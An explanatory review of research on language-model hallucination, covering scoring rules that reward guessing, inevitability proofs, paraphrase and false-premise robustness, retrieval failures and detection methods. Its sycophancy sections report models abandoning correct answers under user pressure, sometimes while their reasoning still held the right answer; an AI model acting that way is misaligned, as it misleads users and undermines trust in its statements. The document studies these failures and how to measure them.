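These results apply to pretrained models, before developers train them to answer questions and to reply "I don't know" when they lack the answer. Kalai and colleagues explain why false answers persist after that training by looking at how tests score answers.

Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Guessing someone's birthday at random, for example, scores an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a response that doesn't help the user but 5 or 6 for a fair response with factual errors.

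Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to announce the penalty in the question. The instructions set a threshold t and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is higher. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). For a model whose chance of being right is q, answering is worthwhile when

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) > 0, that is, when q > t

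At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile from 67%.) A model that is 60% sure can expect

0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and should abstain. At 80% the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, as in the AA-Omniscience index, and 90% gives a penalty of 9.

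Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in both school examinations and hallucination research. Kalai and colleagues mainly add the proposal to state the penalty in the prompt, and they credit Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) with doing so earlier. Stating the penalty matters because no single level of caution suits every penalty. On the SimpleQA Verified results from September 2025, a penalty of 3 per wrong answer gives Claude Opus 4 a score of −29.7 per 100 questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro −75.5, although Gemini had almost three times as many correct answers. Neither model was told of this penalty, so the comparison is unfair to Gemini.

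Kalai and colleagues would rather add stated penalties for errors to established benchmarks than create more hallucination tests, since developers focus most on the established ones. The proposal is sensible where abstaining is a real option. In programming, it would reward a model for admitting that it has no reliable fix, which a user would probably prefer to a broken fix.

### An experiment with stated penalties

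*Nature* published a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA to find out which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains.

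When the questions did not mention scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions included scoring rules, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, and every model scored higher with the safeguard at every penalty.

Abstaining makes no sense at a penalty of 0, so the researchers changed the safeguard there to pick the better of the two answers. This procedure differs from the one that lowered accuracy before, and some of its advantage may come from having a second attempt. The safeguard also requires three model responses per question instead of one, which a developer would have to pay for.

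Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers a model chose to give were wrong, although the rules made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The models responded to the stated penalty, but too weakly. Developers have since released newer versions, and some current models make far fewer false claims, as the AA-Omniscience results show.

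This experiment did not train any model to abstain, and SimpleQA contains only short factual questions, so the results can't show whether a model trained with such penalties on trivia would also abstain in a long legal answer. The fine-tuning study by Gekhman and colleagues offers indirect evidence, since the damage from training on unknown facts carried over only weakly to other kinds of question. Abstaining might carry over just as weakly, so developers should test it on kinds of question left out of training.

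### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) goes further and uses the theory of computation to argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. It assumes a function f that gives the only correct output for every possible input, and counts a model as hallucinating if its output differs from f's for at least one input, however much training the model has had.

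*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* sets out their main argument, which uses a technique called diagonalisation. List all the models in a class as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, with each stage of training as a separate entry, and list all possible inputs as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Then define f so that

f(s₁) ≠ h₁(s₁), f(s₂) ≠ h₂(s₂), f(s₃) ≠ h₃(s₃), …

Every model on the list now gives a wrong output for at least one input. A slightly more elaborate f makes each model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

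The proof is valid, but it shows less than the title suggests. It constructs f to contradict the models, and it does not imply that the facts of medicine or history form such a function. Its definition of hallucination is also so broad that "I don't know" counts as a hallucination wherever f gives an answer, because f allows only one output.

Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates by their definition, but it hallucinates on almost every input by the definition of Xu and colleagues. Each side's conclusion is correct under its own definition. Xu and colleagues have shown that no program can answer every conceivable question correctly, but we can conclude little from this about whether a program has to make things up.

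Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that an argument of this kind cannot explain the practical problems of language models, because infinitely many errors may still be very rare. Suppose that a question has length k with probability 1/2ᵏ, and that a model fails on every question longer than 20. The model fails on infinitely many questions, but a user would ask one of them only about once in a million questions.

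Later surveys have nevertheless adopted the strong claim. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* cites the "unavoidable nature of hallucinations" as a reason current remedies are limited. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* concludes that models need outside help, such as retrieval. Such help is often useful, but this theorem is a poor argument for it, because a model combined with a fixed database is still a computer program, and one could construct an f against the combination as well.

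Despite the title of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala say their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Further training can lower the hallucination rate by making a model worse at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI's chart of GPT-4's calibration fits this account. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and reinforcement learning weakened the match. This is only loose support, because picking one of four letters is very different from writing free text.

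### How strong the case is

The main inequality is mathematically sound, but it gives only a lower bound on the error rate. The false examples in the judging task are random, and a model may reject random errors easily while still writing subtler ones, so a low err_iiv does not guarantee a low error rate. Any response containing a falsehood also counts as an error, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as a fictitious one.

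Miao and Kearns (2025) studied the singleton bound empirically in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They considered using it as an equation to predict hallucination rates, but found that the weights on its terms changed considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They kept only the qualitative relationship between rare facts, calibration and hallucination. They also note that the miscalibration term depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unknown. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining why models make errors on some kinds of fact than for predicting a particular model's error rate.

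The argument about grading is less secure than the proofs. It shows that guessing maximises the score on right-or-wrong tests, but not how much this has influenced the models people use. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. That is plausible, and those of them at OpenAI are well placed to know.

OpenAI's models also provide some evidence against a strong version of the claim. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. The later GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate but made far fewer errors because it often abstained, and OpenAI released it despite the small loss of accuracy. When the researchers stated the scoring rules, GPT-5-mini was also more accurate than o4-mini.

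Better scoring would reduce false answers but not eliminate them, contrary to the published summary of Vempala's talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If the scoring favors answering only above 75% confidence, a perfectly calibrated model should still answer when its confidence is 80%, and one in five of those answers will be wrong. The model also needs good confidence estimates, which a penalty for wrong answers does not provide on its own.

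### New facts from a familiar distribution

In Kalai and colleagues' model, questions in use come from exactly the same distribution as questions in training, and some are new only because no finite sample contains everything. A birthday can therefore be missing from the training data without being out-of-distribution, and errors on it don't require distribution shift. Wang, Hu and colleagues called such items "out-of-example" when they tested ChatGPT.

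More text from the same sources will gradually fill in facts that the sample missed, but it will not help much when users switch to a language that those sources hardly contain. Progress on missing facts may be slow, because new text also brings new rare facts. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections a constant share of the distinct items appears only once, however large the collection grows. The singleton rate can still fall, because it is a share of all examples, and repeats of common items keep adding to that total.

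So hallucination does not require distribution shift, and the general claim that it is an out-of-distribution problem is false. Shift can still raise the error rate a lot. In the example with 1,000 people, the model gets about 20% of birthdays wrong when questions follow the training distribution, and about 50% wrong when half the questions are about the 200 unlearned people. A study that tested only the shifted questions might attribute all the errors to unfamiliar questions, although the model would have made 40% as many without any shift.

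## Changes of wording and misleading context

A model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when the input changes, even though the fact stays the same. The table shows four such input changes, using the atomic number of helium as the example.

| Change | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| None | "What is the atomic number of helium?" | 2 |
| Paraphrase | "Which atomic number does helium have?" | 2 |
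| False premise | "Why does helium have an atomic number of 1?" | It doesn't; the number is 2 |
| Pressure from the user | The model answers "2" and the user replies, "No, I'm certain it's 1" | Still 2 |
| Irrelevant or false text | The prompt also contains a passage about hydrogen, or one that gives helium's number as 1 | 2 |

Current models probably handle all of these for such a well-known fact, but researchers have found failures of each kind on other questions.

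Zhang and colleagues, in their 2025 survey of robustness, give a general definition that fits these cases. In simplified notation, a robust model f keeps the following sum small for the worst alteration of an input X into X′:

L(f(X), Y) + α · L(f(X′), Y′) + β · d(f(X), f(X′))

L measures error against the right outputs Y and Y′, d measures the difference between the model's two outputs, and α and β are weights. The last term rewards consistency even when the answers are wrong, as when a model gives helium's atomic number as 1 in every wording. The false premise is also the only case in the table where the output should change, because a good response has to correct the premise.

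### Rephrased questions

PromptBench, a 2023 benchmark that Chang and colleagues cover in their survey, tested models on prompts in which software had altered the characters, words, sentences or meaning. Models of the time were vulnerable to all four kinds of alteration. These adversarial changes are a poor guide to how models handle ordinary rewording.

Some of the reported sensitivity to wording also came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Results varied much less between templates when a language model graded the answers than when a program looked for an exact match.

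Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, took more care over both problems. They used GPT-4.1-mini to write paraphrases, discarded near-copies, and kept only those that passed two automatic checks for equal meaning. Human annotators then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% of them had exactly the same meaning. The researchers also turned off random sampling so that answers would not vary by chance.

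Across 13 models, rewording the questions usually lowered average accuracy by no more than about five points. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on SimpleQA in the original wording and 37.4% averaged over all wordings. Individual answers were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, depending on the model and the test, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings. Average accuracy changes less because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For example, if 10 answers in 100 go from right to wrong and 9 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by one point.

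Some of these changes are between a wrong answer and an abstention, which the graders counted separately. GPT-3.5's grade changed on 21.8% of the SimpleQA questions, but at most 15.9% can have gained or lost a right answer, because the model got only 9.1% right in the original wording and 6.8% by majority.

Faghih and colleagues take a correct answer to at least one wording of a question as a sign that the model has the knowledge. This test is lenient because each extra wording gives the model another chance to guess correctly. A model that picked at random among four plausible answers would have a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. Their stricter measure, which requires a correct answer to every wording, is a better guide to what a user can rely on.

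The newest GPT model in that study is GPT-4.1, from 2025. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 as well in *Hallucination-R1*. To find harder paraphrases, they trained a small model to rewrite questions and rewarded it when the new version kept the original meaning but led another model to a wrong answer. They then counted how many of a model's originally correct answers became wrong. The table gives GPT-5's results with the stronger of their two paraphrase generators.

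| Questions | Lost after one paraphrase | Lost after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| PopQA | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 6.2% | 14.6% |

These rates are probably higher than for ordinary rewording, because the generator was trained to favour paraphrases that cause errors. A language model also made the final decision on whether two questions meant the same thing, and any mistakes it made would count against GPT-5.

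The two columns together show that the failures on SimpleQuestions are concentrated in certain questions. If every answer had the same 9.9% chance of failing under each paraphrase, about 41% of the answers would fail at least once in five attempts, but only 26% did. GPT-5 seems to have reliable recall of most of the facts it gets right and unreliable recall of a minority.

### Questions with a false premise

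The most direct reply to a question such as "Why does helium have an atomic number of 1?" is an explanation that accepts the false assumption. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) measured how much the strength of such assumptions affects models' answers. They wrote five queries for each of about 13,000 true and false claims about health, science and general knowledge.

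One false claim is that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile. The neutral query asks whether this is true. A stronger query calls the claim widely accepted and asks for more evidence, and the strongest demands a comprehensive report confirming it. Another language model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, and its judgments closely matched human annotators' on a sample of about 400.

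All four models in the table wrote out intermediate reasoning before they answered. The figures are percentages.

| Model | False claims disputed: neutral query | False claims disputed: request for evidence | False claims disputed: demand for a report | True claims supported: neutral query | True claims supported: demand for a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8 | 63.4 | 29.6 | 63.8 | 81.2 |
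| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9 | 67.9 | 52.9 | 66.9 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 | 66.7 | 63.3 | 68.6 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 76.4 | 58.8 | 80.3 | 91.4 |

Stronger wording made the models agree more often with both true and false claims. A test that used only false claims would have missed the increased agreement with true ones and made the models look less accurate overall than they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy across all claims fell from 81.2% to 73.9%, a much smaller drop than on false claims alone.

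Sathyanathan and colleagues report that reasoning models fail to challenge 26% to 42% of false presuppositions. Those averages include the neutral queries, where the four models in the table already left 16% to 21% of the false claims undisputed, and the premise can't have caused those failures. The demand for a report is also a flawed test, because a model may treat it as a writing exercise, like a request for a one-sided essay. The request for evidence is the cleanest test, and the share of false claims that the models disputed there was about 8 to 15 percentage points lower than in the neutral version.

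Reasoning helped a little. When told to write a report, Gemini 2.5 Pro disputed 45.3% of the false claims without reasoning and 58.8% with it. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The failure rate varies widely among small models. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices with 110 questions built on false premises, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist. The model answered 69.1% of them as if they were sound. This rate was 42.7 percentage points higher than a comparable Gemma model's and 56.4 points higher than a Llama model's, so small size does not explain the result. The model also declined only 0.7% of 150 normal questions, so a test for excessive refusals alone would not have revealed the problem.

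*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested whether a model can tell if a question is sound when asked directly, using real questions from a Reddit forum, half of them with a false premise. Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and the others 0.84, a difference too small to be of much use.

Checking each assumption in a question separately works better. In *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, Wang and Blanco (2025) had five models list a question's assumptions and validate each one. For the helium question, these would include that helium's atomic number is 1, which a model can test as a factual claim. This method improved results more than supplying retrieved evidence alone did, and it also shows the user which assumption was false.

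An earlier study, *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024), suggests why a false premise can stop a model from recalling a fact it has stored. It traced the errors to a small number of attention heads (the components that carry information from one part of a text to another) that disturbed this recall. Constraining about 1% of the heads improved performance by nearly 20%.

### Pressure from the user

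Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. Even a question that adds no information, such as "Are you sure?", can have this effect. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), that question changed 4% to 11% of answers, depending on the model, and a false counter-claim changed 15% to 34%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 went from a right answer to a wrong one in 18% of trials. Naming a specific alternative therefore has more effect than expressing doubt. *Not One Belief* (2026) attributes almost all of the effect on short factual answers to the alternative answer itself.

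Real users may argue for longer. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who never gives up a false belief. For up to 25 turns, the simulated user answered the tested model's last reply with a new one-sentence challenge, using tactics that ranged from bad logic to emotional appeals. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user at turn 12.

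The table shows how many of 100 such conversations ended with the model stating the false belief as fact. The totals include the few in which the model failed to give the correct position at the start.

| Model | Wrong from the start | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 97 |

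Few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, so the already high five-turn figures are more relevant to normal use.

The judge is itself a language model, and its errors could inflate the later figures. A conversation ends at the first reply that the judge marks as a collapse. If it wrongly marked 2% of sound replies, a model that never collapsed would still appear to do so in about 38% of conversations over 24 follow-up turns. The actual error rate is probably lower, because on a second set of questions, which involved stereotypes, the same judge marked a collapse within 25 turns in only 20% of GPT-5.6 Terra's conversations.

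Tang and colleagues conclude that the models give way to please the user, not because they lack the knowledge. Their main evidence comes from models whose intermediate reasoning they could read. In 50% to 89% of the cases they analysed where the model gave way, the reasoning still contained the correct position.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that models go along with users' false claims mainly to gain approval. They took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models had answered correctly, and added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong option. In one experiment, they told the model that its answer would be seen either by the user or only by an independent grader. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. If the models were mainly seeking approval, the claim should have had less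 effect when the user could not see the answer.

Both studies may be right about their own settings. The users in Shapira and colleagues' study stated a belief, while those in Tang and colleagues' study kept arguing and sometimes appealed to emotion, the tactic most associated with the model weakening its position. A model can treat a single factual claim as evidence, but twenty rounds of complaint add very little evidence, so there must be another explanation when the model abandons its position at that stage.

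### Irrelevant text

An extra sentence can change a model's answer even if it makes no claim about the question. An early test of this, GSM-IC, added irrelevant information to school-level mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues report that the additions affected the results of every prompting technique in the study. Sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer helped, as did including irrelevant details in the worked examples so that the model could learn to ignore them.

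Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, used a milder distraction, putting a neutral sentence on the same topic before each question. For example, they preceded "What EP did Rosalía release in 2019?" with a statement that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They then compared 30 answers sampled with such sentences to 30 sampled without them. Across 26 models, the answers that shifted more were more likely to be wrong.

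This association matters for all the results on wording, because some failures that look like poor robustness may come from weak knowledge of a fact, for example one that appeared only a few times in training. When a neutral sentence makes a model change a right answer, the model may have had only a slight preference for that answer.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

The surveys of 2023 present retrieval as a major remedy for missing and outdated knowledge. A typical system works as follows:

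1. Software divides a collection of documents into passages and computes a vector for each passage that represents its meaning.
2. When a user asks a question, the software computes a vector for the question in the same way.
3. It compares the question's vector with those of the passages and selects the k closest matches. A web search engine can do this step instead.
4. It places the selected passages in the model's input, together with the question and usually an instruction to rely on them.
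5. The model writes its answer, sometimes with citations.

Including passages d₁, …, d_k with a question x leaves the model's parameters the same and changes only what the answer y is conditioned on, from P(y | x) to P(y | x, d₁, …, d_k). The system's operator can update its knowledge by replacing a document instead of retraining the model. This suits questions like those in FreshQA, whose answers change over time.

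The table compares error rates with and without retrieval. The first three rows are scores that Wang and colleagues collected, converted here to error rates. The last row repeats the HalluHard figures for claims that the cited sources did not support.

| Test | Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Codex | 26.4% | 22.7% |
| Natural Questions | Codex | 59.4% | 54.5% |
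| 2WikiMultihopQA | ChatGPT | 71.8% | 49.0% |
| HalluHard, research questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.9% | 29.5% |

In the older rows, any answer that doesn't exactly match the reference counts as an error, so the true rates are lower. The rows also come from different methods, so they are not comparable with one another. Recent figures for the same model with and without search are hard to find. The newsletter writer dustincoledata reports in *Classroom Edition 4 Why Do AI Models Hallucinate* that search cut factual errors by a factor of two to four in OpenAI's tests. The account is second-hand, but it agrees with the HalluHard result, where the error rate fell by a factor of almost three.

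None of these systems came close to zero errors. Wang and colleagues describe four ways in which retrieval itself leads to mistakes.

**Insufficient documents** don't contain the answer. The model should then say so, but it may guess instead. Kalai and colleagues' analysis of errors also applies to models with search.

**Distracting documents** are accurate but suggest a wrong answer. In one example, a model was asked for the nationality of the director of *Citizen Mavzik* and given a passage describing it as a Russian-language film about a Russian immigrant family. The model answered "Russia", but the director, Alan Melikdjanian, is a Soviet-born American. The passage did not state his nationality, so it is also an insufficient document.

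**False documents** contain misinformation or contradict one another, and the model fails to detect this. Wang and colleagues' example is mistaken. A user asks when James Vincent died. One document gives his date of death as a day in August 2023, and another reports that a jury convicted a James Vincent of murder over a shooting in 2018. Wang and colleagues write that the second document suggests Vincent was murdered in 2018, but it describes him as the killer. The documents don't conflict about a date of death, and they may concern two different men. A good response would have been to ask which one the user meant.

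**Misread documents** contain the right information, but the model misinterprets it, as when it named Gerard III's wife as the wife of Gerard I. People make this kind of mistake too, as the slip over James Vincent shows. Long documents are harder to use. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that models do best when the relevant information is at the beginning or end of a long input and much worse when it is in the middle.

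Retrieval therefore removes one distribution shift and introduces another. The model no longer depends on whether a fact was in its training data, but its input now includes documents that may be unlike the ones it learned to use. Take the earlier example of a model that gets 5% of questions about common facts wrong and 60% of those about rare ones. Suppose that with search, it receives a sound document for 95% of questions and a misleading one for the rest, and gets 3% and 70% of these wrong. Its error rate is then

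0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 70% ≈ 6.4%

Search has greatly improved the model's answers about rare facts but made its answers about common facts slightly worse. A company would miss this decline if it tested the system only on obscure questions, or only with a carefully edited document collection.

### Stored knowledge against supplied knowledge

When a document contradicts what a model has learned, either one may be wrong. Early studies disagreed about which one models follow. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Longpre and colleagues tested models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters and found that the larger ones kept to their stored answers more often. The models also relied more on stored knowledge when the evidence was irrelevant, which is sensible.

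Xie and colleagues later tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 and found them highly receptive to outside evidence that contradicted their stored knowledge, provided it was coherent and convincing. However, the models showed a strong confirmation bias when some of the evidence agreed with that knowledge. These results and the earlier ones are now dated. The two studies also used different models and evidence of different quality, so they don't establish that newer models are more open to correction.

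In more recent experiments by Shapira and colleagues, models followed a false claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher past accuracy for it. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source. Output from a lookup tool was especially influential, which is a concern for retrieval systems because a false document reaches the model in much the same way.

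Following a better source more often is reasonable in itself. Take a simple case with two possible answers, where the model is right with probability q and an independent source is right with probability p. If they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p]

When the model and the source disagree, the model's answer is more likely to be right than wrong if its confidence, q, is greater than the source's accuracy, p. A model that is 95% sure of helium's atomic number should keep its answer when a source that is right 90% of the time contradicts it, since its answer still has a 68% chance of being correct. At 60% confidence, that chance falls to 14%, and the model should switch. To do this well, a model needs good calibration and some way of judging the source.

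Current models differ greatly in how often they adopt suggestions about their answers. In a test by Shapira and colleagues, half of the suggestions corrected a wrong answer and half contradicted a right one. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions from users and 27% of those from credible sources. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

Neither model did well. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least about 96% of the false suggestions from the credible sources, even if it accepted every correct one. Opus 5 can have accepted at most 54% of the correct suggestions, even if it rejected every false one. The two models come from the same developer and generation, so model age alone does not explain the difference between Longpre's and Xie's results.

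Attempts to reduce sycophancy tend to move a model along this scale without making it more discerning. Shapira and colleagues tried system prompts that warned against deferring to the user, and in open models they also adjusted the internal activations. These measures made the models less deferential to users but also less willing to accept claims from reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones). Removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models also made them less responsive to reliable corrections, although their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

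A model that ignores its documents can therefore get a low sycophancy score. Developers of retrieval systems should test a model with both false documents and correct documents that contradict its stored answers, and report the two acceptance rates separately.

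## Detecting hallucinations, and whether detectors work on new data

Models give some wrong answers even with retrieval, so developers want software to detect them. A hallucination detector scores each answer and flags it if the score passes a threshold.

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

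AUROC does not depend on how common wrong answers are, but the share of a detector's flags that are correct does. Suppose a detector flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 35 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so only 27% of its flags are correct. If 500 are wrong, it flags 350 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so 87.5% of its flags are correct. A detector can therefore become much more or less useful on new data while its AUROC stays the same.

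### Agreement between samples

A model that has stored a fact well should give much the same answer every time, whereas a guess is likely to vary. Manakul and colleagues built SelfCheckGPT on this idea. One version works as follows:

1. The model writes the response that needs checking.
2. It writes N more responses to the same prompt, with random sampling switched on.
3. A second model estimates the probability that each extra response Sₙ contradicts a given sentence r of the first response.
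4. The average of these probabilities is the sentence's score.

score(r) = (1/N) · Σ P(Sₙ contradicts r)

If a sentence in the first response gives a writer's birth year as 1931 and four of five extra responses clearly give other years, the sentence scores about 0.8.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar's semantic entropy (2023) applies the same idea to whole answers. The software samples several answers and puts two of them in the same cluster if each follows from the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning. With pᵢ as the probability of cluster i, which the share of answers in it can approximate, the score is

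SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose that ten answers fall into clusters of 7, 2 and 1. Then

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

Ten answers with ten different meanings would score ln 10, or 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The answers are clustered by meaning first so that ten different wordings of one meaning score 0.

Ten identical wrong answers also score 0, so they escape detection. Popular misconceptions and outdated facts are likely to produce such answers, because the training data support them. Wrong guesses about a birthday the model never learned are easier to catch, since they will differ. The method also raises false alarms on questions with many right answers. If a user asks for a French river, ten samples could name ten real rivers and get the highest possible score.

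### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as its input. To build one, researchers ask the model many questions with known answers and record h, the vector of activations at a chosen layer and token. They label each answer right or wrong and fit the weights w and b in

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The probe can then score a new answer without any further samples, but only for someone with access to the model's activations.

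How well a probe detects hallucinations depends heavily on which token it uses. Earlier probes mostly used the last token of the response or of the prompt. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) instead used the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets.

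For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, this change raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on output probabilities. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same questions, the AUROC rose only from 0.81 to 0.83, and output probabilities reached 0.79. The benefit was larger on mathematics, where both models' probes scored above 0.9. The method is more complex than a single linear formula because another language model first had to find the answer tokens.

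Probes may also catch some errors that sampling misses. Orgad and colleagues found cases where a model consistently gave a wrong answer, even though its activations distinguished that answer from the right one. Semantic entropy would be low for such an error. Calderon and colleagues later found that large models often fail to recall facts they have stored, which is consistent with this result.

### Measuring distance from the training data

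An out-of-distribution detector instead tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data, whether or not the model handles them correctly. Ren, Luo and colleagues built one for summarisation and translation systems in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022).

They average the activations for an input's tokens into one vector z, and do the same for a sample of training inputs. They then fit a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to the training vectors, and calculate how far z lies from them:

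MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to a deviation in a direction where the training vectors hardly vary. Some texts are unusual by any standard, so Ren and colleagues subtract the distance to a second Gaussian, fitted to broad web text:

RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

A positive score means the input is closer to general web text than to the training data. The method also calculates a similar score for the model's output.

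The table shows results for a summarising model fine-tuned on BBC news. AUROC here measures how well a score separates other texts from BBC articles, not how well it detects wrong summaries. Perplexity, the comparison score, is high when the model gives its own output a low probability.

| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | RMD of the input | RMD of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
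| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Stories from Reddit | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than chance on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, so the model tended to be more confident in its summaries of them than in its summaries of BBC articles. Ren and colleagues often saw it summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", so a model can evidently be confident on unfamiliar input even when it writes nonsense.

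Distance scores can also fail to detect text from a different source. For an English–French translation model, the input score rated legal texts from another collection as more familiar than in-domain test data, with an AUROC of 0.389. Ren and colleagues found that these texts shared an unusually high proportion of their words with the training data.

A model trained on one publisher's articles may summarise another's well, so Ren and colleagues do not recommend refusing every unfamiliar input. In selective generation, the system instead produces an output only when it expects the quality to be good. Perplexity predicted quality reasonably well on familiar texts, but combining it with distance from the training data worked much better on unfamiliar ones. Distance therefore added information that the model's confidence did not provide, at least for models trained on one narrow task.

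### A statistical test borrowed from OOD detection

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, adapt a procedure that Magesh and others had developed for OOD detection. It combines four scores, all based on 20 sampled answers to a question:

- Semantic entropy, as described above.
- Alpha semantic entropy, which forms the clusters by a different algorithm.
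- Spectral eigenvalue, which treats similarity between answers as a matter of degree and analyses the resulting network of answers.
- Lexical similarity, which measures how many words the answers share.

The method also needs a calibration set C of questions that the model answers well. For each score, it calculates how unusual a new question's result t would be among them:

q = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ t) / (1 + |C|)

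If 19 of 1,000 calibration questions score at least as high as the new one, q is 20/1,001, or about 0.02. The method sorts the K values of q from smallest to largest and flags the question if, for any j, the j-th value is at most

(α / H) · (j / K), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K

α is the acceptable false alarm rate. The full formula also divides by a factor slightly above 1 to allow for the limited size of the calibration set. With four scores and α = 10%, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. Values of 0.020, 0.022, 0.3 and 0.5 would trigger a flag because the second is below its limit of 0.024, even though the first is above its limit of 0.012.

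Li and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation about a passage. The table gives the percentage of hallucination-prone questions that each method detected at a false alarm rate of 10%. Each range covers four models with up to 16 billion parameters.

| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 51–57 | 76–87 |
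| Alpha semantic entropy | 56–71 | 78–90 |
| Spectral eigenvalue | 61–68 | 85–89 |
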